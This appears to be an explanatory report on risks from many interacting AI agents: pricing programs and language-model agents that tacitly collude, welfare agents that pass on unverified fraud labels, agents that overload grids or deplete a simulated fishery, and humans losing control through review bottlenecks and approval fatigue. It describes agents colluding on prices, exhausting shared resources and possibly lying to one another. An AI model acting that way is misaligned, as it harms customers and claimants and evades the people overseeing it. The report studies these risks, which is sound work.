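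### How pricing programs learn to punish a price cut

Sellers can collude openly, by agreeing on a price, or tacitly, by watching and responding to one another to keep prices high without an agreement. According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that algorithms might collude tacitly by themselves dates to around 2015.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known experiment, in which two programs sold similar products in a simulated market and each set a price every round. Suppose there are 1,000 potential customers and each item costs 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn 223 each per round. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 337 on each product. But if both sellers charged 1.92, either could cut its price to 1.66 and earn 412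 per round until the other reacted.

The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each had a table with an entry for every combination of last round's two prices and the price it might charge now. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, each an estimate of long-run profit. A program usually chose the price with the highest entry and sometimes tried another at random. It then updated the entry it had used:

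new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)].

Here *s* is last round's pair of prices, *p* the price chosen, π the profit it earned and *s*′ the new pair of prices. The term max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′) is the highest profit the program can expect from there. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much weight the program gives to future profit.

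That last term lowers the value of a price cut today if it leads to a price war tomorrow. Suppose both programs charge 1.92 and one of them tries 1.66, which earns it an extra 75. The other program would lose about 40 per cent of its customers if it stayed at 1.92. Its table shows, from earlier rounds against cheap rivals, that a lower price earns more, so it cuts its price too. If both then earn the competitive 223 for just one round, the program that cut first loses 114, more than it gained. Its entry for cutting the price falls, and after enough such episodes it drops below the entry for staying at 1.92. The other program learns the same lesson from its own cuts. Nobody wrote a rule for punishing rivals, but price cuts become unprofitable because each program picks its most profitable reply to them.

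Calvano and colleagues checked for this threat by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The rival also cut its price, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The programs exchanged no messages, but on average two of them ended up 85 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly profit, or about 320 per round on the scale used here. The figure was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

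The pricing programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take centuries if they set one price a day. A company would have to train its program in a simulation first, or use one with some information about how prices work already built in.

### Language models need less practice

Because language models are trained on a great deal of text about prices, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave language-model agents a pricing task to find out whether they would reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and why. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that the three researchers claim to be the first to test this experimentally.

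The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small changes in their instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, substantially changed how far above it they went. For instance, a reminder that lower prices sell more units led to lower prices. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. A shop owner who tells an agent to maximise long-run profit could therefore affect what customers pay through seemingly harmless wording.

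Agents raise prices less when they differ in patience or information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes experiments with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Agents with equal patience and equal information charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The gap shrank to 10 per cent when one agent was less patient than the other, and to 7 per cent when they had unequal access to past prices.

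Patience matters because the reward for a price cut comes at once and the punishment comes later. In the market modelled by Calvano and colleagues, a cut gains a seller 75 now, and a one-round price war costs it 114 in the next round. The cut is therefore profitable for any seller that values next round's profit at less than about 66 per cent of this round's. Adding more agents also broke up the collusion, but using models of different sizes did not, because one agent led and the other followed. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion also survived differences in cost and demand, so only some kinds of variety seem to protect customers.

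Agents can also collude in ways other than raising prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which firms run by language models, with a memory of past rounds, divided up the market without communicating directly, each specialising in some of the products. It also covers a study in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. An agent sent to find the best deal might not help a customer much if the shop has learned how that agent chooses.

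### Does this happen in real markets?

Some of the best field evidence on pricing software comes from petrol stations in Germany. Margins rose where two local competitors had both adopted the software, but not where only one had. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews this finding along with price patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. The petrol result is consistent with programs needing another program to learn with, but also with both stations having bought the same software from the same supplier.

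Prices can also rise for a simpler reason, which doesn't require any program to learn to punish anyone. Other research in the same review found that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, all sellers charge customers more. A slow seller has little to gain from a price cut that a fast rival will match within minutes.

There is good evidence that pricing software can raise real prices. The evidence that programs taught themselves to collude is weaker, because outsiders can see the prices but usually not the code or the training behind them. Most studies also cover markets with only two sellers, and both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder to sustain when there are more.

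Collusion is easier in electricity markets because bids are visible, prices change often and programs do much of the bidding. Darius and colleagues describe how it could develop there. One company's agent raises its price slightly. A competitor's agent detects the change and finds that it can raise its own price without losing customers. The first agent then keeps the higher price or tries an even higher one. The household agent from earlier sections would still choose the cheapest bid, but all the bids would be too high.

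Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has warned of this possibility. In a simulation of competing charging stations for electric cars, the programs scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion. Darius and colleagues call these scores "clear evidence" of moderate collusion in energy markets, which is too strong a claim for a simulation.

### RealPage: shared data and common software

Darius and colleagues also give RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, as a real example of tacit collusion. But the allegation in the court documents is that competing landlords supplied confidential data to RealPage and used its software to align their rents. No one alleges there that separate programs learned on their own to cooperate.

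The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the case that the US government and several states brought against RealPage in August 2024. RealPage's software used rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from competing buildings. According to the complaint, rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents above the competitive level. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings about the software. Fortune (2025) notes that landlords did not have to follow the software's recommendations, but the states allege that RealPage used several methods to get landlords to accept them automatically.

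The US government has settled its own claims against RealPage. A federal judge approved the agreement in May 2026, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* (2024). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages. Its software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. Data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. Any limit on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

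*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court in Tennessee has approved the settlement of a class action by renters. The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

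The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that around the start of October a court refused to dismiss the states' case against the company. RealPage has won a preliminary injunction against a New York law on rent-setting software. Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction* reports that the state has asked the court to lift the injunction.

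The federal settlement deals with the data that landlords shared, and would do little against programs like those of Calvano and colleagues. It still lets the software use a landlord's own records and public information, including advertised rents. Two separate programs that read only advertised rents could in principle still learn to punish each other's rent cuts, and a regulator would find no shared confidential data or secret meeting.

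### A welfare score that nobody designed

Agents can also shut a person out of public services without agreeing to do so. Darius and colleagues imagined how this might happen in a welfare system. They know of no multi-agent system in use in welfare systems today and call their analysis "explicitly prospective". In their scenario, citizens' agents apply for benefits, and public offices' agents check the claims, make payments and look for fraud.

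Imagine that a delivery driver called Sam applies for housing benefit, and the housing office's agent marks him as a high fraud risk. The agent isn't allowed to use his ethnicity to estimate that risk, but it can use his postcode, household size and type of work. If these are closely correlated with ethnicity, they can act as proxies for it, even if no one intended that.

Agents at the job centre and the tax office then receive the "high risk" label without the data behind it or the model's error rate, and store it as a fact about Sam, like his age. Because these agents were trained on similar data, they tend to label him high risk themselves, and each office treats the others' labels as confirmation of its own.

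An example with invented numbers shows why this is a mistake. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are committing fraud, and the housing agent flags 80 per cent of them along with 5 per cent of the honest applicants. It would flag 16 fraudsters and 49 honest people, so only about a quarter of those flagged would be fraudsters. If a second office ran an equally accurate, independent check on the flagged applicants, about 84 per cent of those flagged twice would be fraudsters. If the second office's agent only repeated the first verdict, the share would still be about a quarter, and all 49 honest people would have two flags against them.

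Sam now faces more requests for documents, longer delays and perhaps a home visit, while people with a low score have less paperwork. The checks also produce data that seem to justify them. Suppose two districts both have a fraud rate of 2 per cent, but inspectors make 900 checks in one and 100 in the other. They will find about 18 cases in the first and 2 in the second. If they assign next year's checks in proportion to cases found, the first district will get 900 again.

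Sam may react by applying less often or by having his agent word each form more carefully. The offices' agents could treat fewer applications as a sign that he needs less help, and careful wording as a sign that he is hiding something. If many people apply less, the government may cut the budget. Human supervisors still hear appeals, but they have heavy workloads and good reasons to trust the system. Eventually Sam stops applying, although no office has banned him and he has no single decision to appeal.

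Each step is plausible, but the whole chain is less likely than any one of them. If each of the five steps after the first flag had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about 17 per cent of the time. A shorter chain could still do harm, because Sam loses money as soon as one delayed payment makes him miss his rent.

### What happened in the Netherlands

The scenario draws heavily on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, tax evasion and breaches of labour law. SyRI combined records from different parts of government, including data on where people lived, the size of their households and the benefits they received. It did not officially use data on ethnicity, but the authorities applied the system only in poor neighbourhoods. Other agencies could receive its risk reports, and the people concerned were not told about them. Some of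 those affected said they felt like second-class citizens. A court in The Hague stopped the system in 2020 after campaigners sued.

SyRI is good evidence for the beginning of Sam's story, where ordinary records stand in for protected characteristics and a hidden label can move between offices. It is not evidence for the later stages, because it was not a group of interacting agents. Australia's "Robodebt" programme, an automated scheme for claiming back benefits, shows that a much simpler system can also do great damage. An official inquiry called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Interacting agents would be harder for courts to deal with, because ordering a government to stop one system is easier than tracing a label through many.

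Darius and colleagues combined the risks in this scenario with those from energy markets and earlier research. Their taxonomy has 17 risks in seven categories:

| Category | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Inadequate communication; observation sensitivity; uncontrollable communication | Offices exchange a label without its error rate |
| Start-up | Initial signal propagation | An early mistake about Sam shapes every later decision |
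| Limit (where a system settles over time) | Collective quality deterioration; strong coupling; herding; strategic misalignment | Claimants sensibly apply less, which seems to confirm that they need less |
| Exit | Emergent distrust | Citizens' agents stop dealing with the offices |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; power imbalance; tacit collusion | Suppliers' agents keep electricity prices high |
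| Resource management | Mismanagement of shared resources; discriminatory resource allocation | Honest people in one district wait longer for payments |
| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; lack of system-level safety; chaotic negative behaviour | Agents that each passed a test cause harm together |

The exit category usefully adds to the work of Hammond and colleagues, because a public service can fail when people leave it, even if its software keeps running. However, the taxonomy gives no probabilities, and Darius and colleagues left the question of how to prevent these risks to later research.

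### Who chooses what the agents aim for?

The people harmed by these failures usually had no part in designing the agents. Landlords, not tenants, discussed pricing at the RealPage meetings. Sam did not choose the data that the housing office used to judge him. Compensation can also miss some of those harmed. The renters' settlement covers people who paid rent in a building licensed to use the software, so it gives nothing to a family that found the rent too high and moved further from work.

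Much of this harm follows from the objective that someone gave the agents. In the formula for Q-learning, π is the seller's profit, and the customer appears only as a source of sales. A program that overcharges everyone is therefore meeting its objective, and a more accurate version might raise prices further.

In the invented welfare example, the agent scores 80 per cent if the housing office measures success by the share of fraud detected. If the office instead measures how many eligible people receive their money on time, the same flags, from the same data and model, count as 49 failures. Choosing between these measures is a political decision about whose losses matter more, even when a software team makes it while setting up a dashboard. SyRI's developers worked under pressure to cut spending, and Darius and colleagues report that saving money and improving efficiency were the system's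 central goals.

People also differ in how well they can protect themselves. In the scenario, a wealthy citizen can keep an agent separate from other personal data. Someone who relies on food aid, a housing grant or subsidised music lessons for a child has to share data with each office. The people who need the most help would therefore give the offices' agents the most data to judge them by.

### Can agents make markets and services fairer?

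Agents might also help many of the people they could harm. A citizen's agent could find benefits the citizen has never heard of, fill in the forms and object when a payment is late. That would matter most to people who can't afford an adviser. Darius and colleagues include such agents in their scenario, but the evidence they cite is about governments using AI to improve budget forecasts, detect fraud and speed up decisions. It indicates that AI can do these things. Faster decisions help someone waiting for rent money, but the evidence does not show that more eligible people get paid.

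In markets, the case for agents is stronger. They let a small shop respond to competitors as quickly as a large one, and can help new sellers enter. The German petrol stations that were alone in adopting pricing software did not gain higher margins, so it does not automatically hurt customers. Agents also made prices more accurate in the simulated market of Ross and colleagues. The experiments with DeepSeek-R1 suggest that a market with many different sellers may stay competitive even if all of them use agents.

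The RealPage settlement is meant to keep some of these benefits. Landlords can still use the software, and a narrow exception lets RealPage fill gaps in a new building's records with data from another owner's building in a different urban area. The Justice Department wanted smaller and less established owners to be able to use the product too. A small landlord can therefore still get a recommended rent, but the software can no longer base it on private rent data from a competitor's building nearby.

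## What happens when many agents share a physical resource?

Agents that never exchange a message can still overload a power line, a street or a lake they all use. Suppose 100,000 homes each have an agent that runs a 3-kilowatt water heater for 20 minutes when electricity is cheap. If the cheap hour begins at 2 a.m. and every agent switches its heater on then, demand jumps by 300 megawatts and falls back at 2:20. If each agent picks a random starting time within the hour, the added demand climbs for 20 minutes and levels off near 100 megawatts, because about a third of the heaters are on at any moment. Both plans use 100 megawatt-hours and give every family hot water by morning.

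At this scale, chance has little effect on the second plan. The number of heaters running would typically differ from the average by about 150, which changes demand by less than half a megawatt. Chance matters more on a single street, where random starting times can overload a transformer even if they protect the national grid. If ten homes share a transformer, six or more of their heaters would be on together about 8 per cent of the time during the plateau.

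### Thermostats and car chargers

A signal can synchronise machines that normally run at different times. In a large group of air conditioners, some are usually on while others wait for their rooms to warm up. *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (2012) simulates such a group, which draws a steady 60 megawatts. When an operator switches every unit off for ten minutes and then restores normal control, the load jumps above 100 megawatts. Many rooms have become too warm in the meantime, so more units start at once than were running before.

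Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, found that changing many thermostats' settings at the same moment causes swings in power demand. They designed a method that gets the units to switch on and off at different times again, without a central controller or communication between units. They proved that it works for identical units, and simulations suggest that it also works for mixed ones.

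The number of appliances that respond also matters. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (2017) describes a simple simulation in which the evening peak falls if 1 per cent of appliances avoid the expensive hour. If 10 per cent avoid it, they might create a new peak just after it. A company that tested its agent in a few hundred homes would see the benefit but not the new peak.

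Some of the best field evidence comes from electric cars. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024) randomly divided the owners of 202 cars in Alberta, Canada, into three groups. One group earned 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home at night or around midday. The second earned the same for all home charging but let an app choose the times. The third carried on as before. The researchers then assigned the cars in sets of ten to "virtual transformers", imaginary shared connections with a capacity of 12 to 24 kilowatts, and added the usual demand of ten homes.

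The cheap hours moved charging away from the evening, as intended. But so many cars then charged at once that the virtual transformers exceeded their capacity more than twice as often as in the evening peaks before the experiment. To avoid this, the app charged the cars in a set one after another, with each ready when its owner needed it. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) reports that this managed charging halved the number of overloads.

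This is good evidence that coordination can relieve a grid, although the ten cars in a set were not neighbours and the researchers chose tight limits more often than loose ones. Owners who stayed in the managed group overrode the app in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. However, 20 of the group's 70 cars left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the cheap-hours group. Software faults probably explain many of these departures, but some owners may have disliked giving up control. A transformer can briefly carry twice its rated load, so a violation does not mean a power cut, but frequent overloads wear the transformer out sooner.

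A second field trial took place at public charging stations in the Dutch city of Utrecht. *The overlooked price feedback* reports that the operator's software followed wholesale prices and a network charge that rose with the load on the local transformer. The grid was congested about 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.6 per cent under uncontrolled charging, a reduction of 21 per cent.

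### Does a rising price solve the problem?

Simulations of car charging often produce large peaks in demand. In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026), 30 per cent of homes have an electric car, 30 per cent have a heat pump, and each home minimises its own bill. Together the homes push the local transformer to 253 per cent of its rated capacity. A network fee that varies with the time of day doesn't help much, because the weekly peak moves into the low-fee hours in 99 of 104 weeks and keeps at least 89.8 per cent of its height. A central scheduler removes all the overloads caused by demand.

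Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, argues that most such studies overstate the danger because they fix the price in advance, as did 34 of the 38 simulation studies Hirth reviewed. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, that hour stops being the cheapest, and some agents do better by choosing another. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with a car that charged according to price. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260 per cent, after allowing for the extra electricity the cars used. When prices responded to charging, it rose by only 5 per cent.

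The objection is strong for a whole country, but it assumes that electric cars are spread evenly and that electricity retailers correctly predict how all the cars will respond. One street full of electric cars has little effect on a national price, and Hirth's own simulations show new peaks in such places. Hirth also mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not predict the response correctly. A retailer that adjusts late gives agents old information, which can set off the swings described earlier for delayed systems.

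The third assumption is that hourly averages are detailed enough. In the water-heater example, an hourly model would record an average of 100 megawatts between 2 and 3 a.m. if every agent started at once, and 83 megawatts if they started at random. It would miss the 300-megawatt spike. Hirth also reviewed six studies based on field experiments or smart-meter data, and five of them found new peaks. Those studies come from places where few people have electric cars, so they don't establish how prices would respond if most people did.

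### The Fraunhofer power market

Darius and colleagues, who work at a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, describe a hypothetical smart grid in which agents trade electricity for homes, power companies and groups of small producers. Nobody has observed the events in this scenario, and the researchers did not simulate them.

Its first pattern is herding. When a favourable weather forecast produces a positive signal, trading agents that scan the news buy electricity, and the price rises slightly. Other agents and human traders who follow trends then buy too. Energy news sites report the rise, which attracts more buyers. Eventually the price has little to do with the cost of generating power, and an unexpected event, such as a power station failure, can make it crash.

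The trigger is odd, since more wind and sun normally make electricity cheaper. A bubble in next-hour electricity is also short-lived, because someone has to use the power when the hour arrives. Darius and colleagues cite evidence for herding in energy from traders' behaviour during oil-price swings and economic crises. Oil is much easier to store than electricity, so bubbles in it can last longer.

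Another pattern in the scenario is a chaotic market with three kinds of agent. Trend-followers buy when prices rise. Contrarians sell when the price is above what they consider the true value and buy when it is below. Manipulators make small purchases to imitate the start of a trend, then sell to the trend-followers at a higher price.

One might expect contrarians to calm the market, but a small calculation shows why they may not. Let *x*ₜ be the gap between the price and its true value in round *t*. Trend-followers add *g* times the last change, and contrarians remove *c* times the gap:

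*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *g*(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁) − *c* *x*ₜ.

With *g* = 1.1 and no contrarians, a price rise of €1 grows into an ever larger bubble. With contrarians of strength *c* = 0.5, the price instead goes through growing swings, from €1.60 above its true value to €2.01 below it and then €2.47 above it. If *g* is 0.9, the same contrarians bring the price back to its true value. A regulator would therefore need to know how strongly trend-followers react, but the scenario includes no estimate of this. Because household agents follow the price, a sudden crash could start thousands of water heaters even if the grid had no extra power available.

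### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation apps can overload a street in a similar way, because each one looks for its own driver's fastest route. For example, a trip might take 20 minutes on a main road, and 5 minutes plus one minute for every 20 cars an hour on a side street. The apps send more drivers down the side street until it carries 300 cars an hour, when the trip there also takes 20 minutes. At that point nobody saves any time, and the residents have 300 more cars an hour outside their homes.

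If only 150 cars an hour used the side street, the trip would take 12.5 minutes. Those 150 drivers would each save 7.5 minutes, and the others would lose nothing. Apps that offer everyone the fastest route can't keep traffic at that level, because another driver would still save time by taking the side street. Outdated traffic data would make things worse. If 1,000 drivers all took the side street because a report showed it was empty, their trip would take 55 minutes.

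These numbers are invented, and they leave out one benefit of diversion. Traffic on a real main road usually speeds up when cars leave it, so an app that spread drivers over several routes could relieve congestion.

In *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) expect similar conflicts when self-driving cars from many manufacturers share the roads. They discuss a rule that subtracts a penalty from the score an agent tries to maximize when the agent takes too much of a shared resource. In the side-street example, a penalty equivalent to 7.5 minutes would hold traffic at 150 cars. The penalty would work only if every company's app applied it, since impatient drivers could switch to one that didn't.

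### Fishing from the same lake

A shared lake poses a problem that a road does not, because what agents take today reduces what is available later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave this problem to groups of five language-model agents in a simulation called GovSim. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. The five agents can therefore each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 11 tons, the lake starts the next three months with 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the fourth catch empties it.

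Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what the others had taken and then talked. Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake, a shared pasture and a river that factories polluted. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 46.7 per cent, and most models never succeeded. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, their survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

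In the four most successful models, preventing agents from talking to each other increased overuse by about 22 per cent. When they could talk, they usually agreed on a limit that the resource could sustain. Agents also lasted four months longer on average when their instructions included a warning about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the lake experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake stocked in every run, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month. They also mixed the models. A group with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted the year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents the group survived in only one run of three, and with three it collapsed immediately.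 In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to take 10 after a DeepSeek-V3 agent warned it about the lake. But the agents could talk only after the first catch, too late for a group that had already emptied the lake.

More recent experiments without conversation mostly ended badly. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model manage homes that drew on a shared energy store. The homes together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round, and all three models tested preserved the store when it could replace at least that much. When it could replace no more than 9.17, the agents emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They could have avoided this by following a common policy that the researchers calculated, which kept the store at a healthy level.

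The agents' instructions warned that heavy use could reduce the store's capacity for the whole group. The homes kept power because they could buy it from the ordinary grid. They made more than 90 per cent of those purchases in the second half of the run, after the agents had depleted the store. Two of the three models were small, cheap versions, and the game differed from GovSim in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much it would have helped the agents to talk to each other.

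Copies of one model have particular trouble sharing a resource because they tend to make the same choice. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, proved that two agents choosing independently from eight targets with the same probabilities will pick the same target at least one time in eight. In a version of GovSim without conversation, their agents sustained the resource for an average of about three of the 12 months (26.5 per cent). Asking each agent to predict what the others would do helped only slightly, because an agent that expected the others to harvest had a reason to harvest first.

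Yuan and colleagues had more success with a method that relied on public labels, such as A0 and A1, instead of prediction. New instructions told each agent to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, and then to take the part that matched its label. The resource now lasted 85.2 per cent of the time, or about ten months. This is encouraging for identical agents, but these agents shared both a model and instructions, and a designer cannot count on that when agents have different owners.

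Agents can also try to govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write rules as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, no agent starved during the 12 rounds in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent when agents could only talk. After correcting for the number of tests, Rehm finds that this difference could be due to chance. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, everyone survived in 2.5 per cent of runs with rule-making and in none with talk alone. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, then voted the proposal down.

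Letting agents talk to one another may cause harm that these experiments do not measure. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether communication leads agents to cooperate or makes it easier for them to manipulate one another. For example, a household agent could promise to wait its turn to charge the car and then charge it anyway.

### How much electricity do the agents use?

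Agents also draw on a shared resource when they run, because every reply from a language model uses computing time and electricity. In GovSim, five agents that each make one decision a month need at least 60 model calls a year, whereas a single agent managing the lake would need 12. Conversation requires more computation. If each agent writes 200 tokens and reads what all the others wrote, a group of five reads 4,000 tokens per round and a group of 50 reads 490,000. Token counts are only a rough guide to energy use, because storing and reusing text that a model has already processed can reduce the computation needed.

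Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time available. Most of the models they ran themselves needed one Nvidia A100 chip, and the largest needed two. The chip's maximum power is 300 to 400 watts, depending on the version, so one chip would use at most 21 to 28 kilowatt-hours in that time. A home electric car charger can use as much in two and a half hours. The estimate leaves out cooling, the rest of the computer and every model they reached through a paid service, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It also covers only groups of agents, so we can't tell from it how much energy using a single agent would have saved.

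Whether a household agent is worth having could depend on how much electricity each model call uses, which is uncertain. An agent that calls a model every half hour would use about 0.05 kilowatt-hours a day at 1 watt-hour a call, or about 0.5 at 10 watt-hours. The cars in Hirth's simulation charge about 5 kilowatt-hours a day at home, so the agent would add about 1 per cent or 10 per cent to the electricity it manages.

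Letting models reason for longer does not reliably improve their decisions either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the scarcest version of their experiment with the models set to reason for longer. Gemini depleted the store much less, but GPT and Grok did no better than before. In Rehm's scarcest version, longer reasoning raised the survival rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Starting the group with a reserve of 100 units had the same effect.

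Model calls can create the same kind of peak as the water heaters. If a million household agents all call a model on the half hour, its provider receives a million requests at once. If each agent first waits a random time of up to half an hour, the provider receives about 556 requests a second.

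## How do people lose control of many agents at once?

A family can check what its own energy agent buys, but nobody can check every purchase made by a million such agents. People can lose control of a large group of agents in five ways, even if no agent resists its owner. The agents may act faster than people can review their actions, or each person may see only a few of them. There may be no one with authority over all of them. People may stop checking because the agents usually get things right. A society may also come to need the agents so much that it can't switch them off.

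### Agents act faster than people can review

Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and each takes 40 actions an hour that matter enough to check, such as paying an invoice or changing a customer's record. That makes 20,000 actions an hour. At 30 seconds each, checking them takes about 167 hours. The company therefore needs about 167 people reviewing around the clock. If they each work 40 hours a week, it has to employ about 700 reviewers, not counting cover for holidays.

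When there are too few reviewers to check every action, the agents must either wait or act unchecked. A hundred people can check 12,000 actions an hour. If the agents proposed 20,000 an hour and waited for approval, 64,000 actions would be queued by the end of an eight-hour shift.

Checking a random 2 per cent of actions takes only three or four people, and it works fairly well for common faults. If one action in 100 is harmful, the reviewers will see one about every 15 minutes, by which time the agents will have taken about 50 harmful actions. Rare faults are much harder to catch. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the agents take 48 harmful actions a day and the reviewers see about one of them, which may be too late to reverse a payment or recover a deleted file.

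### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, staff at the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a single automated system, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The official account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The system was a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and no procedure required a colleague to check the work. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded so that it could stop when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. The new code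 reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Customer orders with that setting activated Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled them. The router turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before trading opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The account also collected trades from several sources, so senior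 staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too. Meanwhile, the router stayed connected to the market because Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

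Knight owned all eight servers and had the right to shut them down. If eight companies had each owned one, seven would have found nothing wrong with their own systems, and someone would have had to identify the eighth company and persuade it to stop trading. The other seven might reasonably have gone back to their old software as a precaution, which would have set off the same fault on their servers.

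Switching off Knight's faulty system might not have been enough, because other owners' programs respond to the prices it creates, as they did in the flash crash of 2010. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10 per cent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

### Nobody sees the whole

A group of agents can cause harm while each stays within its owner's limits. Suppose 200 firms each let an agent hold up to £1 million of the same share, and every agent buys up to its limit. Together they hold £200 million. If bad news then leads them all to sell at once, the price could collapse, even though no firm's monitoring system had shown a breach. No single firm could add up the holdings, though an exchange or a regulator might be able to.

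Even a single owner can miss the connection between two parts of a system. At Knight, one part of the order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. When a system spans several companies, an investigator may have to piece together what happened from separate records. Reid and colleagues warn that messages between agents can also drift into forms that people cannot read, and then even complete records might not explain much.

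### Nobody has authority over every agent

People who see a problem may be unable to stop the agents causing it. Reid and colleagues describe three tiers in which control shrinks as agents cross organisational boundaries. A company that owns every agent can stop them all. When several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each can stop only its own agents and must rely on the rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no common rules. Faisal Hoque, a technology entrepreneur quoted in *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet* in Communications of the ACM, says that a kill switch is possible for a particular application but not for all AI, because that would mean switching off the whole network.

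An owner can always switch off its own agent, but this may achieve little if others keep theirs running. If 10,000 household agents overload the local grid, a family that has switched off its agent still loses power. A shop that switches off its pricing agent may lose customers to shops that keep theirs. Each owner might prefer that everyone stopped, yet have a reason not to go first. For now, the problem is most pressing in automated trading and pricing, and on sites like Moltbook, where many owners already take part.

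### People stop checking what usually works

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence on how people supervise agents, because many ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they look more closely at larger decisions. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

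In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6 per cent.

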